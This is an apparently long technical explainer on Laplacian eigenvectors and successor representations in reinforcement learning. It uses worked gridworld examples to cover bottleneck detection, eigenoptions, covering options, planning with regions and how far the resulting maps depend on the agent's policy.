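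The shape of the eigenvector is better evidence. In the six-state maze, the step at the door makes up 56% of the drop from one end to the other, and the values on each side of the door are nearly constant. In the corridor, the largest step is 16% of the total, only 5% larger than the steps next to it. A plateau followed by a jump suggests a door, whereas a steady slope suggests distance. The later eigenvalues also help. In the maze they rise from 0.146 to 1, but in the corridor they rise from 0.049 to 0.191 and then 0.412, with no obvious point at which to stop counting regions.

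A bottleneck can also be missing from the second eigenvector. The University of Waterloo notes describe two long rings, with each state on one ring weakly linked to its partner on the other. Suppose each ring has 100 states and the links between rings have a weight of 0.01, against 1 for the links within a ring. An agent then changes rings on about one move in 200, so the best cut clearly runs between the rings. But the second eigenvector is a slow wave around the ring, with the same values on both, so on its own it makes the environment look like a single ring. Dividing the states by those values gives a cut with four times the conductance of the best one. The pattern that separates the rings comes sixth, after the constant pattern and four waves. The eigenvectors are ordered by how little their values change between linked states, with each change weighted by the strength of the link. Although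 each link between the rings is weak, there are 100 of them, and the total change across them is larger than the total for any of those four waves.

### Open squares and arbitrary signs

In a 10 × 10 room with no interior walls, the pattern that varies from left to right and the one that varies from top to bottom have the same eigenvalue, 0.0245. As with the tied eigenvectors of the six-state maze, any mixture of the two is equally valid, so one program might return a left–right split and another a contrast between diagonal corners. The direction of the split is therefore arbitrary. Adding one column breaks the tie, and the second eigenvector then always varies along the longer side.

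The four equal rooms have the same ambiguity. In the sketch above, the two diagonal patterns have the same eigenvalue, and adding or subtracting them gives (1, 1, −1, −1) or (1, −1, −1, 1), which separate the maze into halves. The diagonal contrasts and the halves describe a symmetrical maze equally well. It is sensible to check the eigenvalues before interpreting a picture, and to treat eigenvectors with equal or nearly equal eigenvalues as a group. *Towards Better Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Graph Drawing* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) presents a training objective that recovers the individual eigenvectors, but its proof assumes that no two eigenvalues are equal, so the proof doesn't cover the open square.

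Even when no two eigenvalues are equal, each eigenvector's sign is arbitrary and independent of the others, so it means nothing that a room is red in both the second and third pictures.

### Distances between states

A state's Laplacian representation is its values on the first few non-constant eigenvectors, used as coordinates. Flipping signs or mixing tied eigenvectors changes the pictures but not the distances between states in this representation, provided we include every member of a tied group. Researchers had assumed that states close together in this representation are easy to reach from one another, and had rewarded agents for reducing this distance to a goal. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2022), several of whom had relied on this assumption a year earlier, found in *Reachability-Aware Laplacian Representation in Reinforcement Learning* that it is often false.

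The ten-state corridor is enough to show the failure. The table gives the distance from each state to state 10, using only the second and third eigenvectors, each of length 1:

| State | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain distance | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Rescaled distance | 3.99 | 3.82 | 3.56 | 3.31 | 3.02 | 2.57 | 1.91 | 1.13 | 0.42 |

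In the first row, state 5 is further from state 10 than state 1 is. An agent that walks straight towards the goal would be penalised for most of the first half of its journey. This happens because the third eigenvector has similar values at the two ends of the corridor and very different ones in the middle. Adding more eigenvectors doesn't fix the problem. If we include all of them, every pair of states is exactly √2 apart, so the distances contain no information.

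The second row uses the remedy Wang and colleagues propose, dividing each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. This gives smooth eigenvectors more weight, and in the corridor the distance falls at every step. Each heat map keeps its shape because the rescaling only multiplies its eigenvector by a constant.

With all the non-constant eigenvectors included, the square of the rescaled distance is exactly proportional to the commute time, the average number of steps that a random walk takes to get from one state to the other and back. Commute time can differ between pairs of states that are the same number of steps apart. In the six-state maze, state 3 is one step from both state 1 and state 4, so an agent that already knows the way can make either round trip in two steps. But the commute time is 12 between states 1 and 3 and 18 between states 3 and 4, because a random walk usually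 takes many steps to go through the door.

The stretching at boundaries may be an advantage in a model of human judgement. People tend to overestimate the distance between two places on opposite sides of a state or national border. Stachenfeld and colleagues obtained a similar bias using the plain distance between two rows of the SR. This distance grew without limit as they made a barrier harder to cross. When P is symmetric, it also gives more weight to the smooth eigenvectors, because it weights each one by its SR eigenvalue.

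Wang and colleagues tested their rescaling in two gridworlds, with 391 and 611 states, and two continuous mazes. Along routes to a goal, the plain distance rose in places, while the rescaled distance fell throughout. They then trained agents with a reward that averaged the task's own reward (−1 for every step before the goal) and the negative distance to the goal. With the rescaled distance, agents reached the same performance in fewer than half as many steps. Without rescaling, exact eigenvectors did about as badly as those estimated by a neural network, which suggests that the problem was the distance itself and not the estimate. Performance had levelled off by ten dimensions.

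In their last experiment, they used the distances to look for bottlenecks directly. They defined a state's centrality as 1 divided by the sum of its distances to all other states, and marked a fifth of the states as bottlenecks. (They wrote that these were the states with the lowest centrality, but by their definition they should be those with the highest.) The rescaled distances picked out places that many routes pass through, while the plain distances missed some of these and included states away from the centre. But centrality is highest in the middle of an environment, whether or not the middle is narrow. The same rule would mark a fifth of the states even in an open square, and would mark states 5 and 6 in the ten-state corridor.

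## From eigenvectors to subgoals and eigenoptions

Machado, Bellemare and Bowling (2017), in *A Laplacian Framework for Option Discovery in Reinforcement Learning*, also used eigenvectors to choose destinations for an agent. In a maze of four rooms, their agent went through the doors and stopped in the corners. Researchers look for bottlenecks partly because the doors themselves seem to be sensible destinations. An agent that can walk to any door on command should get around a building faster than one that decides each step separately.

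### Options and eigenpurposes

An option is a multi-step behavior that an agent can choose the same way it chooses a single (primitive) action. It consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy that picks actions while it runs, and a rule for stopping. When the option stops, the agent chooses again.

Programmers often write options by hand. Machado and colleagues wanted the agent to find its own before it had seen any reward from the environment, so they made the eigenvectors themselves into rewards. An eigenpurpose pays the agent at each step for the change in one eigenvector e:

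r(s, s′) = e(s′) − e(s)

An eigenoption is the option that maximises this reward. To find a set of eigenoptions, the agent goes through five steps:

1. Follow some policy, usually the uniform random one, and estimate the SR from the resulting moves.
2. Compute the eigenvectors of the SR and keep those with the largest eigenvalues. Leave out the constant eigenvector, because its eigenpurpose is zero everywhere.
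3. Define two eigenpurposes for each eigenvector, one from e and one from −e, since the sign is arbitrary.
4. For each eigenpurpose, learn a policy that maximises the discounted sum of rewards. The agent has one extra action here, *terminate*, which ends the option and is worth 0.
5. Stop the option in every state where no other action has a positive value, and let the agent start it in all the remaining states.

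The 2017 paper took its eigenvectors from the normalised Laplacian. In *Eigenoption Discovery*, Machado and colleagues replaced the Laplacian with an SR estimated from experience, and extended the method to Atari games with pixels as input.

In the six-state maze, the second eigenvector is (1, 1, 0.56, −0.56, −1, −1). Suppose the agent starts in state 1 and is rewarded for moving to states with lower entries in this vector. It receives 0.44 for moving to state 3, 1.12 for going through the door to state 4, and 0.44 for moving to state 5. With a discount factor of 0.9, the option's value is 1.80 in states 1 and 2, 1.52 in state 3 and 0.44 in state 4. In state 5, staying put or moving to state 6 gives no reward. Returning to state 4 gives a reward of −0.44, and the agent can recover that loss only at a discount. The option therefore stops in state 5, and it would stop in state 6 for the same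 reason.

The agent receives some reward at every step of the route, which makes the policy easy to learn. If it received a reward only on arrival, it would have to reach the destination by chance before it could learn anything.

### Why an eigenoption always stops

Let w be the pattern that the agent is trying to increase, either e or −e. For an agent that starts in s₀ and visits s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted rewards rearrange to

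Σ γᵗ [w(sₜ₊₁) − w(sₜ)] = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ w(sₜ₊₁) − w(s₀)

The weights (1 − γ)γᵗ sum to 1, so the first term on the right is an average of w over the states ahead, with nearer states counting for more. (An agent that has stopped counts as staying where it is.) An option is worth starting if this average exceeds the value of w at the present state. No average can exceed the highest value of w, so the agent has nothing to gain once it reaches a state where w is highest. This is why every eigenoption has at least one state where it stops, as a theorem of Machado and colleagues guarantees.

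It may also stop at a lower peak. Take the fourth eigenvector of the ten-state corridor:

(0.90, 0.16, −0.72, −1, −0.46, 0.46, 1, 0.72, −0.16, −0.90)

The highest value is in state 7, but an agent in state 1 has to pass through states with much lower values to get there. With γ = 0.9, the discounted return for going is −0.44, so the option stops in state 1. With γ = 0.99, the return is 0.03, so the agent goes. The discount factor affects where the options end, even though it doesn't change the eigenvectors.

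### Crossing a door and stopping at one

Going through the door in the six-state maze gives the agent more than half of the total reward of 2, because the eigenvector changes fastest at a bottleneck. The agent still doesn't stop there, since the subgoal is where the eigenvector can't increase any further, usually deep inside a room. Stachenfeld and colleagues had suggested that an agent could use the division at a doorway as a subgoal. Eigenoptions start from the same division but take the agent past it to the far end.

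In the four-room maze, the two eigenoptions of the second eigenvector end in diagonally opposite corners. Machado and colleagues report that the fifth eigenoption is the first to stop at the entrance to a doorway. The six-state maze illustrates how this happens. One of its later eigenvectors is (1, 1, −2, −2, 1, 1), and an agent that moves toward lower values goes to state 3 or 4 and stops beside the door. But two other eigenvectors have the same eigenvalue, so a program might return a mixture of them all whose options end somewhere else.

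The choice of Laplacian also matters more for eigenoptions than for the pictures, because an eigenoption stops at an extreme of its eigenvector. In *Eigenoption Discovery*, Machado and colleagues noticed that eigenoptions from the normalised Laplacian of a plain graph stopped one tile away from the corners, whereas those from the SR reached them. They attributed this to the missing self-loops. The same thing happens in the ten-state corridor. On a plain graph, the second eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian is proportional to 1 in state 1 and 1.33 in state 2, because state 2 has two neighbours and state 1 has only one. The option therefore stops one state short of the end.

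### Diffusion time

Whether corners make better subgoals than doors depends on what the agent needs them for. An exploring agent needs to be able to reach every part of the environment. Diffusion time measures this as the expected number of decisions the agent takes to get from one random state to another when it chooses at random among its primitive actions and options.

The table gives exact results for the six-state maze. It compares an agent with no options, one with the two eigenoptions of the second eigenvector, and one with two options that go to states 3 and 4. Each eigenoption chooses at random between its two tied end states.

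| Options | Decisions to reach state 3 or 4 | Decisions to reach any other state | Diffusion time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 15.0 | 12.6 |
| Two eigenoptions | 7.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 |
| Two options ending at the door | 3.0 | 11.0 | 8.3 |

The door options mostly improve access to states that were already easy to reach. The eigenoptions more than halve the time to reach the hard ones but barely change the time to reach the door.

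In these figures, a three-step option counts as one decision, and a state counts as reached only if a decision ends there. Both conventions are open to question. If we count steps instead, and include the states the agent passes on the way, the averages become 12.6, 6.7 and 8.9. The order is the same, and an agent with eigenoptions now reaches the states beside the door in about 3.2 steps, because it walks through them often.

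Badly chosen options do more harm in larger rooms. Machado and colleagues calculated diffusion times for an open 10 × 10 room, an I-shaped maze, and the four-room maze. In the four-room maze, options that led to the doorways made the diffusion time longer than it was with no options. An agent that keeps going back to a door rarely takes enough primitive actions in a row to reach a far corner, because one option can undo dozens of them.

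The first few eigenoptions hurt exploration in all three environments. They are available almost everywhere and lead to only a handful of places, so an agent that chooses at random keeps returning to them. Diffusion time fell well below its starting point only once the agent had more eigenoptions. The later ones tend to be shorter. In the open room, for instance, the fourth stops twice as often as the second, which lets the agent explore the areas in between. Shorter options alone don't explain the improvement, because options that led to randomly chosen states helped only when the agent had hundreds of them.

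### When doorway options slow learning

Diffusion time describes an agent that never learns. In *The Utility of Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning* (2008), published nine years before eigenoptions were introduced, Jong, Hester and Stone tested doorway options in agents that learn. They used a four-room gridworld with a goal near the corner diagonally opposite the starting room. Their baseline was Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action in each state and usually takes the best one.

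In one experiment, the researchers told the agent after 20 episodes where the four doorways were. It learned routes to them by experience replay, which means updating its estimates again from stored moves. From then on it did much better than plain Q-learning. But a third agent, which had no options and used the same number of replay updates on the task itself, improved just as much. The gains in earlier demonstrations of doorway options may therefore have come from replay.

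In another experiment, the agent had the doorways as subgoals from the start and learned the routes to them while learning the task. It needed substantially more steps per episode than plain Q-learning. Jong and colleagues attribute this to how the agent explored early on rather than to its changing routes.

This shows that doorway options can slow learning even in an environment that seems well suited to them. Jong and colleagues didn't test options with other destinations, so the result doesn't show whether those would have done better. It also doesn't show that doorways are bad subgoals for planning. Most shortest routes between rooms go through doorways, and an agent that plans with a model can consider an option without executing it, whereas an agent that explores has to take real steps for every option it picks.

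### Learning with eigenoptions

In *Eigenoption Discovery*, Machado and colleagues ran the whole procedure from experience in a maze of rooms. The agent wandered at random in episodes of 100 steps and learned the SR with a step size of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9. After 500 episodes, the leading eigenvectors were almost perfect. After 100 episodes, the estimate did not yet cover every room properly, but the eigenoptions derived from it already reduced the diffusion time considerably.

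The researchers then gave those early options to a Q-learning agent. During training, the agent chose randomly among primitive actions and options, and used the resulting moves to learn the values of the primitive actions. Averaged over 24 separate estimates of the SR with 100 runs each, it learned good routes to the goal faster than the same algorithm without options. This comparison doesn't count the experience the agent used to learn the SR and the options. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that an agent would normally make up for it by using the same options for many tasks.

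### Covering options

The eigenoption method doesn't specify how many options the agent should have. There can be up to twice as many as there are states, and the first few may do harm. Covering options, which Jinnai, Park, Abel and Konidaris introduced in 2019, use only the second eigenvector of the Laplacian. One option takes the agent from the state with the lowest value in that eigenvector to the state with the highest, and another takes it back. In the six-state maze, these options could go from state 1 to state 5 and back.

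Each new option counts as an extra line in the graph. The procedure then computes the second eigenvector of the new graph and adds the next pair. The aim is to shorten the cover time, which is the number of steps a random walk needs to visit every state. Each round lowers an upper bound on the expected cover time.

In *Temporal Abstraction*, Machado and colleagues compared eigenoptions with covering options in the four-room maze, first using the exact eigenvectors. Adding a few eigenoptions made the average diffusion time much longer. A few covering options lengthened it less, because the agent can start each of them in only one state, and a single covering option lowered the median. Once there were enough options to improve on primitive actions, however, eigenoptions gave the lower average. The researchers conclude that using, say, ten eigenvectors at once is better than using the second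 one ten times.

Covering options did worse when the agent had a task to learn. The researchers chose ten pairs of start and goal states at random and trained Q-learning agents for 50 episodes, each up to 1,000 steps long. The agents explored 5% of the time and could pick an option only then. As few as four eigenoptions sped up learning and did not hurt it in any of the ten tasks. Covering options didn't help in any of them. An agent has to be in exactly the right state to start one, and then has to pick it from among its other choices.

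Four eigenoptions helped these learners, even though having only a few eigenoptions lengthens the diffusion time. This is partly because Q-learning updates its estimates in every state an option passes through, while diffusion time doesn't account for those states. Diffusion time is a poor guide to learning speed when there are only a few options.

When the agents had to estimate the SR from experience, eigenoptions still worked, but covering options substantially raised the average diffusion time. This happened because the agent rarely used the covering options it already had and kept discovering similar ones.

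### The option discovery cycle

All of these experiments let the agent see most of the maze before it had to find any options. In a large environment, a random walk may never cover that much. *Temporal Abstraction* therefore describes option discovery as a cycle. The agent collects experience, learns a representation, derives a reward from it, learns to maximise that reward, and stores the result as an option. The new option takes the agent to places it couldn't easily reach before, so the agent has better data for the next round.

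Machado and colleagues built an algorithm, covering eigenoptions, that adds one option per round. It uses the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue of an unfinished SR estimate. This eigenvector differs from that of an accurate SR, which would be constant and therefore useless.

For example, suppose an agent knows the left room of the six-state maze well, but its episode has ended in state 4 every time it went through the door. It has never left state 4, so its estimated SR still has zeros in the rows for states 4, 5 and 6. The first eigenvector of this estimate is (1, 1, 0.73, 0, 0, 0). The algorithm picks the sign that makes the sum of the entries negative, so the agent is rewarded for moving to states with higher entries in (−1, −1, −0.73, 0, 0, 0). It earns 0.27 for going from state 1 to state 3 and 0.73 for going through the door. The option stops in state 4 because the agent has no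 recorded moves from there.

This option ends beside a door only because the agent's knowledge ends there. The eigenvector reflects where the agent has been, and it flattens as the estimate improves. If the episodes had ended in the middle of a corridor, the option would have led there instead. In one run that Machado and colleagues illustrate, the first option likewise took the agent close to a hallway at the edge of its starting room, and over the next three rounds it moved through the other rooms.

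They measured the benefit in the four-room maze with episodes of 100 steps, each starting in the same corner. The agent completed one round of the cycle per episode and picked options with a probability of 5%. On average over 100 runs, it needed 2,301 steps to visit every state, while an agent that took random primitive actions needed 27,032. The slowest run with options took 5,793 steps, and the slowest without them took 95,118. These step counts leave out the computation needed for learning, since the algorithm went over its stored moves 100 times to learn the SR and 1,000 times to learn each option. A random walk is also a weak baseline, but the gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss.

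Every new option also changes the policy that collects the data, and with it the SR and the later eigenvectors.

### Credit for whole options

In the experiments so far, the agents used eigenoptions to explore and then chose primitive actions to earn reward. In *A Study of Value-Aware Eigenoptions*, Kotamreddy and Machado (2025) asked whether the options also help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier choices led to a reward. Their agents learned a value for every option as well as every action, so they could learn to choose an option because it often leads to the goal.

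They tested this in mazes of four and nine rooms, with 100 runs for each combination of start and goal. The agents received their eigenoptions in advance. In nearly all configurations, agents that learned values for these options reached the goal faster than agents that used them only to explore. They also outperformed agents that learned values for doorway options. This is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of subgoal in a learning agent, though it slightly favors eigenoptions because the researchers tuned the number of eigenoptions but gave the other agents every doorway option.

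Since better exploration could account for these results, Kotamreddy and Machado separated its effect from that of credit assignment. During training, the agent took only primitive actions but still updated the value of any option that would have taken the same action. After each episode, they tested it with options available. Eigenoptions spread credit more quickly than doorway options at first, but they sometimes left the agent on a longer route for more episodes. This could happen in the six-state maze. If the goal is in state 6 and the eigenoption from state 1 ends in state 5, an agent that relies on it takes four steps instead of three. Every route between the rooms goes through the door, so an option that ends there can always be part of the shortest route.

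The results were mixed when the agents had to discover their options during training. With a new option every 1,000 steps, agents that learned option values learned slightly faster in four rooms than agents that used the options only to explore. In nine rooms, the two groups did about equally well on average. The median was slightly better for agents that learned option values, but they did far worse in a few runs. In one of these, the agent came close to the goal early on, then moved from option to option without taking enough single steps to find it. A wrong value estimate can do more harm for an option than for a primitive action, because an option can take the agent across the maze instead of moving it one step.

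The gains also shrank with neural networks, partly because of the stopping rule. The rule ends an option when no action has a positive value, which is easy to check in a table. In a network, each update shifts the estimates for many states at once, so the researchers dropped the rule and stopped every learned option after ten steps.

### Planning with regions

An agent that has a model of its environment can use the eigenvectors without learning any eigenoptions. *Laplacian Representations for Decision-Time Planning* (Shehmar, Schlegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the rescaled Laplacian representation, in which squared distance approximates commute time. Its planner, ALPS, learns from recorded journeys. It clusters recorded states that are close together in this representation, and links two clusters if the recordings contain a move between them.

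When the planner receives a goal, it finds the shortest path through the clusters and takes their centres as subgoals. To reach the next centre, it simulates many action sequences with a learned model, favours those that bring the agent closer to the centre in the representation, carries out the first action of the best one, and then plans again. The subgoals are therefore in the middle of well-connected regions, and the borders between clusters tend to fall at bottlenecks.

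Shehmar and colleagues compared ALPS with PcLast, a similar planner that gets its distances from a different learned representation. To make the comparison fair, they switched off a component of ALPS that imitates the recorded actions. In a maze of rooms, ALPS reached the goal in 96% of attempts and PcLast in 57%. With a single cluster, and so no subgoals, the figures were 92% and 30%. Most of ALPS's advantage in this maze came from the distances, and the subgoals added only four percentage points to its success rate.

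Subgoals mattered much more in the larger mazes of OGBench, a benchmark for agents that learn from recordings. In one of them, the same low-level planner succeeded in 19% of attempts on its own and in 100% with the path through the clusters. In a giant maze where the agent controls a four-legged robot and the recordings contain only short journeys, the full planner succeeded in 92% of attempts, compared with 2% for the best of six methods that don't use a model.

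Mazes with teleporters exposed one limit of the representation. A teleporter may send the agent somewhere useful or trap it for good. Teleporting is one-way, but the Laplacian that ALPS learns is symmetric, so it loses the direction of travel, as in the three-state ring. The entrances and exits therefore end up close together in the representation, and the planner heads for teleporters it should avoid. In one of these mazes it succeeded in only 13% of attempts, against 44% for the best alternative, although it did better in others.

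The other difficulty came from tasks in which a robot arm moves cubes. ALPS succeeded in 68% of attempts with one cube, matching the best alternative. With two cubes it succeeded in only 2%, compared with 40% for the best alternative. A state in these tasks includes the position of every cube, even one the arm isn't touching, so two identical arm movements can be far apart in the representation just because the idle cube is in a different place.

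## Whether the map shows the environment or the policy

An eigenvector of the SR is a map of the environment only if an agent with a different policy would produce a similar eigenvector there. The definition of the SR doesn't guarantee this. The SR depends only on the transition matrix P and the discount factor, and the discount factor doesn't affect the eigenvectors. P combines the agent's policy with the environment's dynamics, so many pairs of environment and policy give the same P and therefore the same eigenvectors.

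### A jammed door and an avoided door

Suppose the sticking door in the six-state maze now jams on 97% of attempts, while the agent still chooses uniformly among its three actions. In a second maze, the door always opens, and states 3 and 4 offer a fourth action, waiting. In those states, the second agent tries the door 1% of the time and waits as often as the first agent gets stuck. The table compares what happens in state 3, and state 4 mirrors it.

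| In state 3 | Jammed door | Avoided door |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the agent tries the door | 0.333 | 0.01 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 0.03 | 1 |
| Chance of moving to state 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Chance of staying in state 3 | 0.323 | 0.323 |
| Chance of moving to state 1, and to state 2 | 0.333 each | 0.333 each |

The last three rows are the entries of P, which are the same for both mazes. By symmetry, the second eigenvector has the form (1, 1, a, −a, −1, −1). The average at state 1 gives an eigenvalue of (2 + a)/3 for P, and the average at state 3 must equal that eigenvalue times a, so a² + 1.06a − 2 = 0 and a is 0.98. Both mazes therefore have the second eigenvector (1, 1, 0.98, −0.98, −1, −1), with an SR eigenvalue of 9.44 for γ = 0.9. In the original maze, a was 0.56 and the SR eigenvalue was 4.32.

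Both mazes produce the same picture of two flat blocks with a sharp edge, but the rooms are almost sealed off from each other in only one of them. In that maze, an agent that keeps trying the jammed door needs 33 attempts on average to get through, so a reward of 1 on the other side is worth only 0.21 to it. In the other maze, the agent can walk straight through, and the same reward is worth 0.9. This difference matters to anyone planning a route.

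The full SR can't distinguish the two mazes any more than one eigenvector can. Rearranging the closed form gives P = (I − M⁻¹)/γ, so the SR determines P exactly, but P is the same in both mazes. More data of the same kind would only improve the estimate of that matrix. A record of the agent's actions would distinguish the mazes, because it would contain many failed attempts at the jammed door and none at the other.

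### An agent that heads straight for its goal

A policy can also produce eigenvectors that don't show the rooms at all. The agent in the first section walks from state 1 through states 3 and 4 to state 6 and stays there. Multiplying a pattern by P replaces each state's number with the number at the next state, and state 6 keeps its own. If the eigenvalue is 1, all four numbers must be equal, which gives the constant pattern. For any other eigenvalue, the number at state 6 must be 0. If that eigenvalue isn't 0, the numbers at states 4, 3 and 1 must then be 0 in turn, which leaves no pattern. So the only other eigenvalue is 0, and its pattern is 0 at every state except state 1.

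The only non-constant eigenvector is therefore (1, 0, 0, 0), listed in the order of the route. It marks where the agent started. The same is true of a chain of any length, so an agent that crosses a palace and an agent that crosses a car park have the same picture if they take equally many steps. (Symmetrising P with the stationary distribution is no way out here, because that method excludes a goal the agent never leaves.)

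The same thing happens when the agent sometimes acts at random. If it takes a uniformly random action 10% of the time and otherwise heads for state 6, the second eigenvector over the whole maze is about (1, 1, 0.28, 0.02, 0, 0). This falls by 0.72 between state 1 and state 3, inside the left room, but by only 0.25 at the door. Looking for the steepest change, which worked well for the random walk, would therefore put the door in the wrong place.

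### The uniform random policy

A good reply to all this is that researchers usually compute these eigenvectors under a uniform random policy, and an agent that chooses at random has no goal and doesn't avoid doors. If everyone uses the same policy, differences between pictures should come from differences between environments. This deals with the jammed door, because someone who knows that the policy is uniform can see that an open door would give P(3, 4) = 1/3 and infer from the 0.01 that the door jams.

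A uniform policy still depends on which actions the designer gives the agent. Suppose the designer of the six-state maze includes two actions that both lead through the door. In states 3 and 4, the agent now goes through the door half of the time, although the walls are unchanged. The entry for state 3 in the second eigenvector drops from 0.56 to 0.39, and the share of the eigenvector's total change that occurs at the door drops from 56% to 39%.

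Adding the same number of do-nothing actions to every state leaves the eigenvectors unchanged, because the new matrix is a mixture of P and the identity. The formal definition of an environment includes its list of actions, but eigenvectors that change with the number of actions are still not a map of the spatial layout.

A more serious problem is that a uniform average over actions doesn't show what any single action does. Suppose each of the three actions in the six-state maze moved the agent at random to one of the three possible next states. P and its eigenvectors would be the same as in the original maze, even though the agent could no longer control where it goes. Knowing that the policy is uniform doesn't help distinguish the two mazes, because it is uniform in both. Timers and passing traffic in video games raise the same difficulty, since the agent's actions don't affect them either.

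### Where the agent starts

The policy determines what the agent does in each state but not how often it is there. In the long run, visit frequency doesn't affect a table of transition probabilities. Each row of P contains proportions, so a thousand visits to a state and a million visits lead to the same row. But a neural network that learns eigenvectors from sampled transitions usually weights each transition by how often it occurs, so what it learns depends heavily on where the agent spends its time.

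The six-state maze is enough to show how much. Suppose 90% of the sampled transitions start in the left room and 10% in the right, spread evenly within each room. The agent still moves uniformly at random. If we weight every state and every transition by how often it occurs in the sample, the smoothest non-constant pattern becomes

(0.11, 0.11, 0.03, −0.29, −1, −1)

The pattern is almost flat in the well-visited room. About 64% of its total change now happens inside the right room and only 29% at the door. Few transitions in the right room enter the sample, so changes there add little to the score, and the best pattern therefore changes most in that room.

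Unequal weights do this harm when they come from repeatedly sending the agent back to the same starting point, but not when they come from one long uninterrupted walk, since they are then the stationary weights that belong in the Laplacian. In *Temporal Abstractions-Augmented Temporally Contrastive Learning*, Erraqabi, Machado and colleagues (2022) trained a neural Laplacian representation with random walks that could begin in any state, and again with walks that kept returning to one fixed state. With a fixed start, the chance of finding the agent in a state falls exponentially with the distance from the start.

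Experiments in a U-shaped maze, a T-shaped maze and a maze of four rooms tested how well a linear function of each representation could approximate a task's value function. The fixed start made the approximation much worse, and adding dimensions didn't fix this. In larger mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, a reward based on distances in the fixed-start representation failed to guide the robot to its goal. These failures occurred under the same policy that was supposed to make the map a property of the environment. Each result is an average over only five runs, but the drop in performance is large.

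Erraqabi and colleagues' remedy, TATC, alternates random walks with learned skills that carry the agent to the edge of the area it knows, where it starts the next random walk. From a fixed start, TATC approximated values about as well as the Laplacian representation did when the agent could start in any state. But TATC doesn't produce Laplacian eigenvectors, because the researchers loosened the constraint that makes the network's outputs eigenvectors. They also added a term that pulls together the states along each skill's path, so the agent's learned behaviour shapes the representation again.

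Regions the agent has never seen are a problem for every method, since each has to assume something about them. Côté-Gauthier and colleagues, for instance, assume that an action the agent hasn't tried would leave the agent where it is, so a door is treated as a wall until the agent tries it.

### Decomposing the dynamics action by action

If the trouble comes from averaging over actions, an obvious solution is not to average. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Decomposition Representation for Reinforcement Learning*, work with the probabilities p(s′ | s, a), which don't involve a policy. Their method, SPEDER, looks for two sets of features whose product gives these probabilities:

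p(s′ | s, a) ≈ φ(s, a) · μ(s′)

Suppose the product is exact and the expected reward is also linear in φ, with weights θ. The value of taking action a in state s and then following any policy π is then

Q(s, a) = φ(s, a) · [θ + γ Σ μ(s′) v(s′)], summed over all s′

Only the bracket depends on the policy, through v. The features φ are the same for every policy, so an agent can keep them when its behaviour changes. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) survey methods of this kind in *Spectral Representation-based Reinforcement Learning*, and likewise criticise SR and Laplacian features for tying the description of states to one policy.

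A decomposition of p distinguishes the two mazes because it has to reproduce their different transition probabilities. In state 3, trying the door leads to state 4 with probability 0.03 in one maze and 1 in the other.

A table of one-step transitions doesn't depend on a policy, but it doesn't show the rooms either. For the original six-state maze, the table has a row for each of the 18 state-action pairs and a column for each next state. Every row contains a single 1, and three pairs lead into each state, so the columns are perpendicular and equally long, and all six singular values equal √3. As with tied eigenvectors, any pattern is then as valid as any other, so the decomposition doesn't single out the one that separates the rooms. The SR shows rooms because it chains many steps together, and chaining steps requires a rule for choosing the next action, which is a policy.

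The data can also affect the features, which Ren and colleagues fit to sampled state-action pairs. If there are enough features to reproduce p exactly, the sampling frequencies don't matter as long as every pair occurs, but with fewer features the fit favours the common pairs. In the six-state maze, uneven sampling breaks the tie between singular values, and the leading features pick out single states in order of how often the agent enters them. The features then reflect the agent's visits, which the method was designed to avoid.

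None of this counts against SPEDER for control, its intended purpose, because features can be good for control without making a readable map. Gao and colleagues tested several methods of this family on more than 20 simulated control tasks and report results comparable to or better than those of leading alternatives.

### The default representation

Piray and Daw proposed the default representation in 2021, in a neuroscience study of replanning, habits and cognitive control. Tse, Chandrasekar and Machado (2025), in *Reward-Aware Proto-Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, developed its theory further. It keeps the policy but fixes it in advance. The agent has a default policy and pays a cost whenever its transition probabilities depart from those of the default. If P is the transition matrix of the default policy, r(s) is the reward in each state and c > 0 sets the size of the cost,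 the default representation is

Z = [diag(exp(−r/c)) − P]⁻¹

An entry Z(s, s′) is a sum over all paths from s to s′. Each path is weighted by its probability under the default policy times exp(R/c), where R is the path's total reward. The SR has the same form, but the second factor depends on the path's length instead of its reward.

The matrix Z is useful because it gives optimal values, not just the values of the default policy. When the rewards at the end states change, the agent can use linear algebra to compute its new optimal values from the same matrix. "Optimal" here takes into account the penalty for departing from the default policy.

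Using the default representation makes little difference to reading a map, though. If every state has the same negative reward, the diagonal matrix is a constant k times the identity, so any eigenvector of P with eigenvalue λ is also an eigenvector of Z, with eigenvalue 1/(k − λ). Tse and colleagues prove this equivalence for an SR and a default representation computed under the same policy. The jammed door and the avoided door therefore still give identical pictures. They also give identical optimal values, because the formula uses only P and the rewards, even though the agent can walk through the avoided door and not the jammed one.

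When rewards differ between states, the eigenvectors of Z depend on the rewards as well as on the environment and the policy. If states 5 and 6 of the original maze have a reward of −20, the other states have −1, and c is 10, the first eigenvector of Z, which was constant under equal rewards, becomes (1, 1, 0.82, 0.30, 0.02, 0.02). The values on the right are low because of the low rewards there, although the result looks a lot like a picture of two rooms. Tse and colleagues plot the leading eigenvectors for four gridworlds with low-reward tiles, and the tiles show up clearly. This is useful for an agent that should avoid them. Options derived from the default representation take detours around such regions, whereas eigenoptions from the SR don't take rewards into account.

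*DROGO* (Tse and Machado, 2026) trains a neural network to estimate the logarithm of this first eigenvector directly. Its objective is the sum of the usual Laplacian smoothness term and a penalty that pushes low-reward states towards zero. As c grows, the matrix it decomposes approaches the ordinary Laplacian. The derivation assumes that the agent can sample states uniformly and that its actions come from the default policy, so it keeps both assumptions behind the random-walk picture.

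### Averaging over options

Yu and Lengyel (2026), in *Hierarchical Successor Representation for Robust Transfer*, try to make the successor representation depend less on the policy. Two agents heading for different corners of a room take different steps, but both first have to go through the same door. The hierarchical successor representation therefore describes behaviour using options. It counts the states that the agent visits during an option, then continues the count from wherever the option ends.

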